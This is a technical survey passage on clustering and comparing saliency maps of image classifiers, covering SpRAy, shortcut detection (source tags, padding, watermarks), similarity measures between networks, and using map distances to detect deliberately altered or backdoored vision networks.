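With k = 2, the graph consists of two separate triangles. The eigenvalues of its Laplacian show this without anyone having to draw it. Give each map i a number vᵢ. Then

vᵀLv = Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)², added up over all linked pairs

This sum is zero only if linked maps always have the same number. If chains of links connected all six maps, they would all have to share one number, and the Laplacian would have a single eigenvalue of zero. Here the two triangles are not linked, so each can have its own number, and the Laplacian has two eigenvalues of zero. Its eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate groups.

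Real maps rarely separate so cleanly. If one extra link joined maps 3 and 4, the eigenvalues would be 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one of them is now zero, but there is still a large jump after the second, so we would still count two groups. This jump is the eigengap. To compare classes with different numbers of images, Lapuschkin and colleagues use a normalised Laplacian, which adjusts each link for the degrees of the two maps it joins:

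L_sym = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

An ordinary clustering method then uses the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues to assign each map to a group. Finally, a person looks at the groups and decides what the maps in each have in common. To help with this, Lapuschkin and colleagues plot the maps in two dimensions using t-SNE, which places similar items close together.

The graph can miss rare strategies because every map gets at least k links, even if no other map resembles it. With k = 6, if only three photographs have a tag, each of their maps has at least four links to maps of other photographs, so the three can't form a separate group.

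### Horses, hurdles and boats

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to both their classifiers on all 20 classes of PASCAL VOC 2007. For the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps, the eigenvalues jumped after the third and after the fourth. The maps fell into the four groups described earlier: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding scenery, and two groups for the source tag, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones. The tag probably produced two groups because SpRAy compares maps position by position, and the tag sits in a different place in each format.

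Two comparisons help show whether the groups come from the classifier. In the first, Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered shrunken copies of the photographs instead of the saliency maps. The largest jump came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single connected group. Photographs with similar colours and composition lay near one another, and the tags didn't stand out. This comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because a small line of text almost disappears when a photograph shrinks to 20 by 20 pixels.

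In the second comparison, the convolutional network's maps of the same photographs also formed one connected group, so tags in the photographs can't be enough to produce tag groups. But the researchers used different versions of LRP for the two classifiers, and the Fisher vector maps were much coarser, so part of the contrast could come from how they made the maps.

The interventions described earlier removed this doubt for the tag. The maps had suggested that the classifier relied on the tag, and tests on pictures with the tag cut out or pasted in confirmed this. The researchers already knew about the tag from inspecting maps by eye, so the horse case tested whether SpRAy could find a known strategy.

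The evidence about hurdles is less direct. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared each classifier's recall, the share of horse pictures it recognised, on pictures with and without certain features. The tag raised the Fisher vector classifier's recall considerably and barely affected the network's. Hurdles seemed to help both. But the network's maps marked the jumping horse and the rider's knees, not the hurdle, and pictures with hurdles tend to show a horse from the front in mid-jump. The network may recognise horses more easily in that pose. The difference in recall can't show whether the hurdle or the pose helped, but painting out the hurdles could.

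The second eigenvalue is also a quick way to choose which classes to inspect, because a value close to zero means that the graph nearly splits into separate groups. For the Fisher vector classifier, "horse" had the lowest value of the 20 classes and "boat" the second lowest, with a noticeable gap before the third. The boat maps highlighted the water below the boats and showed the boats themselves as evidence against the class. When the researchers tested a picture of a shipwreck on land, this classifier labelled it "aeroplane", while the network's map still showed the outline of the wreck as evidence for "boat".

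### Aeroplanes and padding

Using SpRAy, the researchers found a small group of the convolutional network's aeroplane maps that marked the top and bottom edges of the image. They had not noticed this when they looked through maps from all 20 classes by hand. The network accepts only square images, so they had scaled each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side, filled the rest of the square by repeating the border pixels, and then used the central 227 by 227 pixels. Many of the aeroplane photographs show a plane against a clear sky, so the padding is a uniform blue band.

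Clustering the raw photographs also produced a distinct group here, of planes in front of blue sky. The group of maps could therefore have been a by-product of the scenes. To find out, Lapuschkin and colleagues made the images square in five other ways and measured the change in the "aeroplane" score:

| How the image was made square | Average effect on aeroplane pictures, compared with copying the border |
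|---|---|
| Random noise in the padding | Largest fall |
| One random colour in the padding | Smaller fall than with noise |
| Sky-blue padding | Smaller fall than with cropping or a random colour |
| Mirroring the picture at its edges | Fall |
| Cropping to a square | Fall |

The fall with noise may have come partly from the noise being unfamiliar to the network, and cropping also enlarges the plane. Comparing sky-blue with other plain colours is more informative, because both fill the same area with a uniform band. In a further check on pictures of other things, padding with a suitable plain colour raised the "aeroplane" score relative to padding with more structure. The effect was larger on average for the roughly 3,800 wide pictures, which need padding at the top and bottom, than for the roughly 900 upright ones, which need it at the sides. This matches a fairly specific prediction from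 the maps, which had marked the top and bottom edges much more strongly than the sides.

The padding accounted for only part of the network's score for aeroplanes. Most of the positive relevance still fell on the planes, and the network recognised the class well. SpRAy had identified the padding as a cue, and the tests with other padding showed roughly how much it contributed to the score.

### Searching a thousand classes

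Reading eigenvalues by hand is practical for 20 classes but not for the 1,000 in ImageNet. Anders and colleagues therefore added a score for how cleanly each class's maps separate. They describe each map by its entries in the eigenvectors, divide the maps into clusters and apply Fisher discriminant analysis, which compares the spread between clusters with the spread inside them. If μ is the overall average and μₖ is the average of cluster k, then in one dimension

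separability = Σ (μₖ − μ)² / Σ (x − μₖ)²

The numerator is a sum over the clusters, and the denominator is a sum over all the maps. The clusters {0, 0.2} and {1, 1.2} score 0.5 / 0.04 = 12.5, while {0, 0.8} and {1, 1.8} score 0.5 / 0.64 = 0.78. Anders and colleagues average the score over several ways of clustering the same maps and call the result τ.

They first tried this on handwritten digits. For each of the ten digits, they made a dataset by colouring about 20% of that digit's images and leaving everything else white, then trained a network on it. They then coloured every image in a validation set to see how much each network depended on the colour. All ten datasets contained the coloured digits in the same proportion, so if the maps reflected only the images, all ten classes should have separated about equally well.

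The maps separated clearly for 0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9. For all of these except 1, the network's accuracy fell below 30% on the coloured set, compared with 98% to 99% on clean images. The networks for 2 and 4 had learned little or nothing about the colour, and their maps hardly separated. This is good evidence that the groups depend on what the classifier learned. Two networks did not fit this pattern. The network for 8 often mistook coloured digits for an 8, but its τ was close to zero. The network for 1 had a high τ, although colour confused it comparatively little, possibly because the researchers kept the scores for red, green and blue separate, so colour could have affected the maps more than the decision.

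They computed τ for a VGG-16 network on ImageNet and inspected the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, the ranking agreed well with their judgement of which classes contained a suspicious cue. In the other two sets, the agreement was little better than chance, and even some of the lowest-ranked classes had such a cue. A high score is therefore a reason to look at a class, but a low score doesn't rule out a suspicious cue.

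The class "laptop" had the highest score because it contained a large cluster of almost identical pictures of the same laptop. Near-duplicates have similar maps under almost any classifier, so this cluster may reflect how people collected the dataset more than how the network works. Other clusters contained pictures of garbage trucks with a watermark, pictures of mannequin heads in the class "stole" (a kind of shawl), and pictures of cartons with Chinese characters across them.

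Anders and colleagues also repeated the analysis with relevance scores from the network's intermediate layers. For swimming trunks, the maps separated best at the fourth of these layers. The two clusters that contributed most to the separation were ordinary pictures of swimming trunks, and the third consisted of bare male torsos, so an automatic rule that flagged the most distinct cluster would have missed the torsos.

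To test whether the suspected cues mattered, the researchers added them to every validation picture from 100 classes. Accuracy collapsed when they added the cutting pattern of a jigsaw puzzle, and the Chinese characters also had a clear effect. The garbage truck watermark hardly changed anything, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. A small watermark from the lower right corner of carton pictures also had little effect. The garbage truck watermark may still help the network recognize garbage trucks, but it rarely overrides the other content in pictures of other things. This kind of test can show that a network uses a cue, but a person still has to decide whether the cue is a shortcut, since the cutting pattern, for example, is arguably what makes a picture a jigsaw puzzle.

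### A reproducibility study from 2026

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested SpRAy under harder conditions. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language, and researchers use the name for classifiers that rely on shortcuts. Methods for correcting such classifiers often need to know which images contain the misleading cue. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to label these images and checked the results against the true labels.

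They used five collections of images, each with two classes and one misleading cue:

- Squares: whether a small square is dark or bright, with the brightness of the background as the cue
- Smiling: whether a person is smiling, with the boldness of a watermark as the cue
- Blond: whether a person has blond hair, with gender as the cue
- Camelyon17: whether tissue contains cancer, with the colour cast of images from each hospital as the cue
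- Follicles: the stage of an ovarian follicle, with its size as the cue

For each of the first four, they made two sets of 1,000 training and validation images. In the first set, the cue fits the label in 98% of each class, leaving ten exceptions per class. In the second, one class has ten exceptions and the cue is evenly split in the other. They trained a ResNet-18 on each set, computed relevance maps at various layers and looked for groups within each class.

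The table shows how well SpRAy identified the exceptions. The last column follows from the accuracies that Delzer and Bender report.

| Set | Class | True exceptions | Images SpRAy put in that group | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, exceptions in both classes | Dark square | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| | Bright square | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Squares, exceptions in one class | Bright square | 10 | 9 | 9 |
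| Smiling, exceptions in both classes | Not smiling | 10 | 30 | 6 |
| | Smiling | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| Camelyon17, exceptions in both classes | Healthy | 10 | No usable group | |
| | Cancer | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| Camelyon17, exceptions in one class | Cancer | 10 | 11 | 9 |

For Blond, neither set produced usable groups, and for Smiling, the set with exceptions in one class produced none. Even large groups could be hard to separate. In the Camelyon17 class where half the images came from each hospital, only 71% of the images in one group and 65% in the other had the right label. For the follicles, the figure ranged from 63% to 97% across groups.

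Some of these failures might have been harmless if the network had not learned the cue. The network trained on Blond was the least affected by its cue and got about 40% of the hardest group right. But the network trained on the Smiling set with exceptions in one class depended so heavily on the watermark that it got only 1% of its hardest group right on new images, and SpRAy still gave no usable groups. The watermark was in every picture and varied continuously from faint to bold, unlike the source tag on the horses, which was either there or not.

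Successful groupings can also be misread. The network trained on Squares with exceptions in both classes classified every training image correctly, but on new images it ignored the square almost completely and went by the background. It must therefore have memorised the exceptions. The smaller group in each class probably consists mostly of these memorised images, so it doesn't show that the network had a second, valid strategy of looking at the square.

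In two cases, the maps fell into unplanned groups. A few Camelyon17 images had a black bar across them, and SpRAy separated those from the rest instead of separating the images by hospital. The Blond pictures often fell into groups by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender think background colour happened to correlate with hair colour in their small sample. If so, the network may have learned a second shortcut, but the groups could also reflect only a visible difference between the pictures. Delzer and Bender had no background labels to check this.

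Even these results took a lot of work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender drew the groups by hand on two-dimensional plots. Of the settings, the choice of layer mattered most. An intermediate layer worked best for Squares, and one near the output worked best for the others. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue could have found the same settings. Maps that looked sensible to them didn't reliably give good groups, and on Squares some poor-looking maps gave very good ones. Good grouping seems to depend on maps being consistent within a group and different between groups, whether or not they are easy to read.

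### Comparing neurons instead of pixels

All of these groupings are easier when a cue stays in the same place across images. When it moves, using relevance at deeper layers helps somewhat, because the neurons there respond to more abstract features. *Less Is More* (Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues, 2024) removes positions from the comparison altogether. Its method, DCNE, describes each map by the neurons whose own maps resemble it.

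The method starts from concept relevance propagation, a version of LRP that produces a separate map for each neuron. For a ResNet-34 this gives about 8,000 maps per image, and the method keeps the 300 with the most relevance. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates many maps as sums of a few basic ones, reduces these to ten. The method then computes the cosine similarity between each of the ten and every neuron's map of the same image. The list of similarities for each of the ten is called a profile. DBSCAN, a clustering method that leaves outliers ungrouped, groups the profiles from all images of a class.

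Suppose one photograph shows a bird's wing on the left and its beak on the right, and another shows the bird facing the other way. One neuron responds to wings and another to beaks.

| | First photograph | Second photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Map of the wing | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Wing neuron's map | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Beak neuron's map | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Profile of the wing map | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

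By cosine distance, the two wing maps are as far apart as possible pixel by pixel, but their profiles are identical.

Kondapaneni and colleagues tested the method on 300 photographs of five bird species, in which they had outlined the features that experts use to identify each bird. For each species, one or two clusters closely matched one of these features, such as the yellow belly of the Cedar Waxwing or the black head stripes of the White-throated Sparrow. Other clusters divided the birds differently from the experts. One combined the orange beak and striped crown of the White-crowned Sparrow, and the two white stripes on a Bohemian Waxwing's wing became separate features.

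The comparison with experts measures plausibility. For one Cedar Waxwing cluster that matched none of the outlined features, the researchers cite a field guide's remark that these birds perch at the tips of thin branches to reach fruit, and they count this as a meaningful feature. But if the network uses branches to identify the bird, a branch without a bird might raise the score, which would make branches a shortcut much like the water around the boats. Only an intervention could show whether the network relies on branches.

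Neuron profiles also have limits. If a neuron responds to both wings and tags, a map that highlights wings can get the same profile as one that highlights tags. And profiles from two networks aren't comparable, because the hundredth neuron in one has no particular connection to the hundredth in the other.

### Comparing the shape of two sets of explanations

Another way to avoid matching positions is to compare only the overall shape of two sets of explanations. *Topological Representations of Local Explanations* (Xenopoulos, Chan and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method called GALE, which treats each explanation as a point and labels it with the probability the classifier gave to one of two classes.

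GALE divides the range of probabilities into overlapping intervals, such as 0 to 0.4, 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.6 to 1. It clusters the explanations within each interval, and each cluster becomes a node in a graph. Two nodes are linked if they share an explanation, which is possible because the intervals overlap. The graph might be a single chain or have branches, loops or separate pieces. A persistence diagram then records the probabilities at which each of these features appears and disappears.

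To compare two diagrams, GALE pairs up their features so that the largest mismatch is as small as possible. That mismatch is called the bottleneck distance. If each diagram has one feature, which lasts from 0.2 to 0.9 in the first and from 0.25 to 0.8 in the second, the starts differ by 0.05 and the ends by 0.1, so the distance is 0.1.

Xenopoulos and colleagues used this to compare explanation methods on tables of data. On a diabetes dataset with eight features, the distance between LIME and SHAP, two methods that estimate each feature's contribution, was 0.00. The distance from either one to the explanations of a separate model, simple enough to interpret directly, was 0.45. In another experiment, they made 20 artificial datasets in which a zero in any column determined the label. With an all-zero baseline, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and SHAP gave explanations with a very different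 shape from those they gave with other baselines, as expected, because the all-zero baseline treated the decisive value as neutral.

Xenopoulos and colleagues tested GALE only on tables with two classes, but they suggest that flattening each map into a list could extend it to images. That wouldn't solve the alignment problem, because the clustering step would still compare maps pixel by pixel. The final comparison also discards what the features are. Suppose one classifier uses a tag for a fifth of its horse pictures, another uses hurdles for a fifth, and both give the same probabilities. Their graphs could have the same shape, and so a distance of zero. A graph's shape also depends on GALE's settings. For the diabetes data, the graphs fell into an average of 4.3 pieces with tuned settings and 36.4 with fixed ones.

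### Comparing maps with a network's activations

Researchers can also use a dissimilarity matrix without sorting the images into groups. Representational similarity analysis, the neuroscience technique mentioned earlier, compares two such matrices for the same images. One matrix might contain the distances between saliency maps and the other the distances between the activations of some layer. The researcher lists the entries above the diagonal of each matrix in the same order and computes the correlation between the two lists. The maps and the activations don't need to have the same size or meaning, because the analysis compares only distances.

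Take four horse photographs. In A and B the classifier relies on the horse, with the maps (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0). In C and D it relies on a tag, which is in the lower left corner in C and the lower right in D, so the maps are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). One layer has a unit that responds to horses and a unit that responds to tags, wherever they are. Its activations are (1, 0) for A and B and (1, 1) for C and D. Adding up absolute differences gives these distances:

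| Pair | Between maps | Between activations |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.2 | 0 |
| A and C | 2 | 1 |
| A and D | 2 | 1 |
| B and C | 2 | 1 |
| B and D | 2 | 1 |
| C and D | 2 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.63. If the tag in D were also in the lower left corner, the last map distance would be 0 and the correlation would rise above 0.99. The maps are equally faithful in both cases, and the layer represents the pictures the same way. A low correlation can therefore result from where things are in the photographs.

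A high correlation is ambiguous too, because two similar photographs usually have similar maps and similar activations. To allow for this, we can build a third matrix from the photographs themselves and calculate a partial correlation, which estimates how closely the first two matrices agree beyond what the third explains. With m for maps, a for activations and p for photographs:

r(m, a given p) = (r_ma − r_mp × r_ap) / √((1 − r_mp²)(1 − r_ap²))

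Suppose the maps correlate 0.6 with the activations and 0.7 with the photographs, and the activations correlate 0.8 with the photographs. The partial correlation between the maps and the activations, controlling for the photographs, is (0.6 − 0.56) / √(0.51 × 0.36), or about 0.09, so nearly all of their apparent agreement could come from the photographs.

The third matrix can use pixels, but conspicuity maps would be a stricter control because they show which parts of a photograph stand out. They are the older kind of saliency map and involve no classifier, so it matters which kind a study used when it reports a similarity analysis of "saliency maps". A matrix built from conspicuity maps describes the photographs, and its correlation with a network's activations isn't evidence about what the network's decisions depend on.

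The large number of distances can also make a result look more certain than it is. A set of 100 photographs gives 4,950 distances, but one unusual map affects 99 of them, so they aren't independent measurements. A suitable test is to shuffle the order of the photographs in one distance matrix thousands of times and count how often the shuffled matrix correlates with the second matrix at least as strongly as the original did.

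## Comparing classifiers by the distance between their saliency maps

Comparing two classifiers on the same photograph avoids having to match positions across photographs. Averaging the distance between their saliency maps over many photographs gives a single number for the pair. Researchers have used these averages to argue that robust networks resemble one another, to check whether networks with similar predictions rely on similar evidence, and to look for networks that someone has altered.

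### Averaging over images and classes

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, survey the ways of comparing two networks and divide them into two families. Representational measures compare the activations of inner layers, and functional measures compare outputs. They put saliency maps in the second family, because the input gradient describes how an output responds to changes in the image. For N images and C classes, the measure is the average cosine similarity

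(1 / NC) × Σᵢ Σ꜀ cos(|∇f꜀(xᵢ)|, |∇g꜀(xᵢ)|)

where f꜀ and g꜀ are the two networks' outputs for class c, and the bars mean that we take the absolute value at every pixel. A value of 1 means that the two maps have the same proportions for every image and every class. The calculation requires access to the weights of both networks but no labels. It can be expensive, since 1,000 ImageNet photographs and all 1,000 classes take a million backward passes per network.

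Taking absolute values hides some differences between classifiers. Suppose two classifiers have the logits 3x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ − x₂. Their gradients are (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have the same absolute values, so the similarity is 1. But brightening the second pixel raises the first logit and lowers the second. If we kept the signs, the similarity would be 0.8.

Taking absolute values raises the cosine similarity expected by chance, as happens whenever all the scores are positive. If the two networks' gradients were unrelated noise, drawn from a normal distribution around zero, the similarity would be close to 0 for the signed maps but close to 2/π, or about 0.64, for their absolute values.

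The outputs in the formula can also be either logits or probabilities. With logits, two networks that give identical probabilities for every image can have a low similarity, because adding the same function of the image to all of one network's logits changes its maps but not its probabilities. Klabunde and colleagues recommend functional measures that correct for factors such as chance agreement and error rates, but this formula has no such correction.

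### Do robust networks grow alike?

The survey credits the measure to Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), who argue in *If you've trained one you've trained them all* that networks of different architectures become more alike as they become more robust to adversarial changes. Their main evidence comes from another technique, image inversion, which addresses a weakness of comparing networks on ordinary photographs. Because dogs have both fur and ears, a network that relies on the fur and one that relies on the ears may respond in the same way to every photograph of a dog.

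Image inversion separates the two cues. The researcher starts from a photograph of something else and adjusts its pixels until a late layer of the first network responds as it does to the dog. If that network uses only fur, the new image gets fur but no ears. A second network that relies on ears will then respond differently to the new image than to the dog. Jones and colleagues used this technique and found that different architectures are less similar than standard measures indicate, but that their similarity rises with robustness. They concluded that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations.

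Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested this claim with four measures of representational similarity on three image datasets. On ImageNet, more robust networks had more similar activations by all four measures. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only one of the four measures rose significantly with robustness for ordinary photographs. With inverted images, the trend held on all three datasets.

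On ordinary photographs, however, pairs of highly robust networks chose the same class less often than pairs of ordinary networks did. By three of the four measures, the robust networks' activations were slightly more similar on photographs where their predictions differed than on those where they agreed. The disagreement seems to come from the last layer, because the networks agreed more often when the researchers replaced it with a newly trained one. The researchers did not compare saliency maps, so they didn't directly test whether robust networks have similar maps. But their results do show that two networks can look nearly the same by one measure and still give different answers.

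Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability*, compared saliency maps from convolutional networks trained with two ordinary procedures and two kinds of adversarial training. They used three collections of photographs with ten classes each, and computed the Spearman correlation between the networks' maps for six saliency methods, including the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM. Maps from the two adversarially trained networks resembled each other more than maps from the two ordinary ones did. Adversarially trained networks with different architectures also had strongly correlated maps. The correlation was weak between maps from an adversarially trained network and maps from an ordinary one.

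Santos and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes networks rely less on shortcuts. They outlined the object by hand in 1,200 photographs and compared the average saliency on the object with the average on the background. The ratio was higher for the adversarially trained networks with every method except guided backpropagation. They acknowledge that an earlier study by Moayeri and colleagues found such networks more sensitive to the background, but criticise it for giving no uncertainty estimates.

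Less noise in the gradients could also explain the higher correlations. If two networks' maps share a pattern and differ only by independent noise, raising the signal-to-noise ratio from 0.6 to 2 raises their cosine similarity from about 0.26 to 0.8 without changing the shared pattern. Averaging the maps of many networks trained with different seeds before comparing them would reduce this effect. Even then, a strong correlation could simply mean that both maps are bright on the object.

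### Six networks that predict the same ratings

Re Depaolini and Hasson's study of perceived authenticity makes two separate comparisons, one between versions of the same network and one between different architectures. Each network performs regression, predicting a rating instead of choosing a class. Its saliency map shows which parts of an image raise or lower the predicted rating.

Twenty-five people rated how authentic AI-generated images look. The researchers left out images of deliberately unrealistic subjects, which reduced the collection from 2,400 images to 1,367. They took six networks that other researchers had trained on other images: VGG16, VGG19, ResNet152, DenseNet161, EfficientNetB3 and Barlow Twins, which is a ResNet trained without labels. They froze the weights of all six and trained a small network, called a head, to predict ratings from each one's final features. The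 ten versions of each architecture differed only in their heads.

People's ratings of authenticity also had a correlation of 0.84 with their ratings of image quality. A network could therefore predict authenticity fairly well by judging only quality. The researchers used partial correlations to measure how well each network predicted authenticity beyond what quality explains. The table shows these results beside the agreement between Grad-CAM maps from different heads on the same network. The last column gives the intersection over union (IoU) of the most salient 5% of pixels, which would be about 0.03 for unrelated maps.

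| Network | Correlation with authenticity | After accounting for quality | Correlation between heads' maps | IoU between heads' maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.81 |

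Freezing the weights makes correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 much easier to get, so they are weaker evidence that each architecture has a stable explanation than they seem. Grad-CAM takes a weighted sum of a network's feature maps, and here all ten heads share the same feature maps. Suppose there are only two feature maps, with values (4, 1, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 1, 0). If one head weights them 0.7 and 0.3, its map is (3.7, 0.7, 0.3, 0). If another reverses the weights, its map is (3.3, 0.3, 0.7, 0). The two heads give the larger weight to different feature maps, but their Grad-CAM maps have a Pearson correlation of 0.98.

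Re Depaolini and Hasson acknowledge that their results measure only the stability of the head, not of the whole network. They also pruned each network before computing Grad-CAM, removing feature maps one at a time as long as this improved predictions on the images they wanted to explain. The maps therefore describe slightly altered networks. LIME maps of different heads were also similar, with average correlations of 0.76 to 0.88.

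Agreement between architectures was much lower. Correlations between the averaged Grad-CAM maps were low to moderate, and the two VGG networks differed most from the rest. The researchers also masked square patches of three sizes around every pixel and recorded how far the predicted rating fell. The average correlation between architectures was close to zero with this method, except between VGG16 and VGG19, where it was 0.35. LIME also gave low correlations, and the highest was again between the two VGG networks.

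Pixel masking took so long that the researchers used only one head per network in this comparison. They couldn't average out differences between heads, and the maps are finer than Grad-CAM's, so noise may account for part of the low agreement. Agreement also varied a lot around the averages. For some images, the masking maps of different networks correlated above 0.5.

The VGG networks' predictions contained almost no information about authenticity beyond image quality, and their Grad-CAM maps differed from those of the networks that captured more. This is consistent with a real difference in what the networks depend on, but VGG16 and VGG19 also have nearly the same architecture, which could explain why their maps resemble each other. The masking maps hardly agreed even among the other four networks, all of which captured some information specific to authenticity.

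The study used only one trained copy of each architecture, so these differences can't be attributed to architecture. Two copies of ResNet152 trained from different seeds might also have different maps. Woerl and colleagues retrained whole networks and found considerable differences between seeds even when the architecture was fixed. A fair test would compare the distance between architectures with the distance between separately trained copies of the same architecture.

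The saliency maps contained information that the predictions didn't. Predictions from different heads correlated at about 0.85 for both EfficientNetB3 and VGG16, but the IoU between the heads' maps was 0.46 for EfficientNetB3 and 0.81 for VGG16. However, the heads' predictions weren't significantly more accurate on images where their maps agreed closely.

The averaged predictions of all 60 heads correlated at 0.73 with people's ratings, compared with 0.64 for the best single architecture in the same experiment. Re Depaolini and Hasson take this as a sign that the architectures capture different evidence. But averaging also cancels random errors, which could explain part of the gain even if every network uses the same evidence. They conclude that such maps are only weak evidence about which parts of an image influence people, since one architecture's maps might be right or several might each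 capture part of the answer.

### An anomaly score for altered networks

With networks that someone has deliberately altered, we know in advance that they differ and can check whether the distance between maps reveals it. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, trained 12 normal ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different seeds. They compared these with 24 altered networks with the same architecture. Ten had alterations that mostly lowered their accuracy noticeably:

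- Three learned from images with added random noise.
- Six had adversarial training of various strengths.
- One learned from stylised images, which made it rely more on shape and less on texture.

The other 14 had subtler alterations:

- Six had a backdoor, or trojan, set off by a particular trigger in the image.
- Four learned from images of which 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% had the number of the correct class printed in the lower right corner.
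- Three learned without any images of one class: backpacks, academic gowns or Welsh springer spaniels.
- One learned from images with blurred faces.

For each image, Denain and Steinhardt divide two average distances:

anomaly score = (average distance from the network's map to the normal networks' maps) / (average distance between two normal networks' maps)

Suppose two normal networks' maps are 0.30 apart on average, and a new network's map is 0.36 from theirs. The new network's score is 0.36 / 0.30 = 1.2. Dividing by 0.30 accounts for how much maps vary between seeds, which a raw distance doesn't. It also puts saliency methods with very different amounts of noise on a common scale.

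Each network's score is averaged over 50 ImageNet test images, and a network counts as detected as abnormal only if its average is higher than that of every normal network. Distance is measured with LPIPS, with AlexNet as the network that compares the pictures.

The table gives the number of altered networks that each method detected. Guided Grad-CAM had the same results as Grad-CAM. The last column is for caricatures, which are synthetic pictures, not saliency maps. Each caricature activates a layer in much the same way as the original photograph. The researchers averaged the caricature scores from seven layers.

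| Alteration | Networks | Guided backpropagation | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Stylised training images | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial training | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Backdoor | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Class number in the corner | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One class missing | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
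| Total | 24 | 15 | 15 | 13 | 17 |

All of the methods detected every large alteration except the weakest form of adversarial training, which some missed. These detections are less useful than they seem, because most of these altered networks were also less accurate. The stylised network, for example, classified only 60% of the validation images correctly, so its accuracy alone would have shown that it was different.

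Integrated Gradients' detection of the class numbers is more impressive. It picked out all four networks, even though the numbers had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy in the networks trained with them on only some images. This is unlikely to be chance, because if the four networks were no different from the 12 normal ones, all four would score higher than all 12 only once in 1,820 such tests.

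For the same reason, Integrated Gradients' detection of a single backdoor is much less convincing. If six networks were no different from the 12 normal ones, one of the six would have the highest score of all 18 a third of the time. Denain and Steinhardt's rule therefore works reasonably well for a single network, where the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 13, but a few detections in a larger group can easily be accidental.

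The researchers repeated the test with two other networks inside LPIPS and got broadly similar results, but some of the counts changed a lot. Guided backpropagation detected four of the six backdoors with AlexNet, one with VGG and five with SqueezeNet. With VGG or SqueezeNet, it also detected one of the three networks with a missing class. The saliency maps were the same each time, so the differences come entirely from the distance measure.

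Denain and Steinhardt designed the test to be easy. Their normal networks differ only in their random seeds. In practice, networks also differ in architecture and training settings, which would make a small anomaly harder to spot. Half of the backdoors were also unusually obvious, because the attack had altered 30% to 50% of the training data. Denain and Steinhardt therefore treat a failure as strong evidence against a method and a success as weak evidence for it.

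For the missing classes, however, the choice of images probably matters more than the saliency method. Each of these networks lacked one class out of 1,000, so a random sample of 50 test images has about a 5% chance of including any from the missing class. On images from other classes, the network may behave like a normal one, and a faithful map should then look normal too.

### Detection and localisation

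A second test checks whether the anomaly score can identify the images that a network treats unusually. For each altered network, Denain and Steinhardt chose 40 ordinary images and 40 on which they knew the network behaved differently, such as images with the backdoor's trigger or images of the missing class. They computed the anomaly score for each image, then the probability that a random image from the second set has a higher score than a random image from the first. A probability of 50% is no better than guessing, and anything between 40% and 60% could be chance.

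| Alteration | Guided backpropagation | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, range over six networks | 100% | 94–99% | 95–99% | 96–100% |
| Blurred faces | 87% | 85% | 76% | 79% |
| Class number on 10% of training images | 72% | 82% | 53% | 51% |
| Class number on 30% | 77% | 77% | 55% | 70% |
| Class number on 50% | 80% | 85% | 53% | 64% |
| Class number on 100% | 69% | 42% | 53% | 57% |
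| No spaniels | 69% | 57% | 81% | 74% |
| No academic gowns | 43% | 61% | 58% | 40% |
| No backpacks | 58% | 46% | 59% | 58% |

Integrated Gradients detected only one of six backdoors in the first test, but here it separated images with and without the trigger almost perfectly for all six. The first test used ordinary images, on which a network with a backdoor behaves almost normally. Results for the blurred-faces network also depended on the images used. No method had flagged it as abnormal on random images, but all four saliency methods performed above chance on pictures of harmonicas with people's faces in them. Blurring had lowered accuracy most for the harmonica class.

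A small average distance between two networks' saliency maps means only that the maps are similar on the images tested. Localisation avoids this limitation because the researcher supplies images that trigger the unusual behaviour. But someone who already has such images could usually find the fault by comparing the networks' predictions on them.

The backdoor results may also depend partly on the choice of class. Each map is computed for the class its network predicts, so when the trigger changes the altered network's prediction, its map and the normal networks' maps are for different classes. The maps could then differ even if all the networks responded to the same regions. This is probably not the whole explanation, since guided backpropagation reached 100% even though its maps usually depend little on the class. Computing every map for the same class would show how much of the distance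 comes from the change of class.

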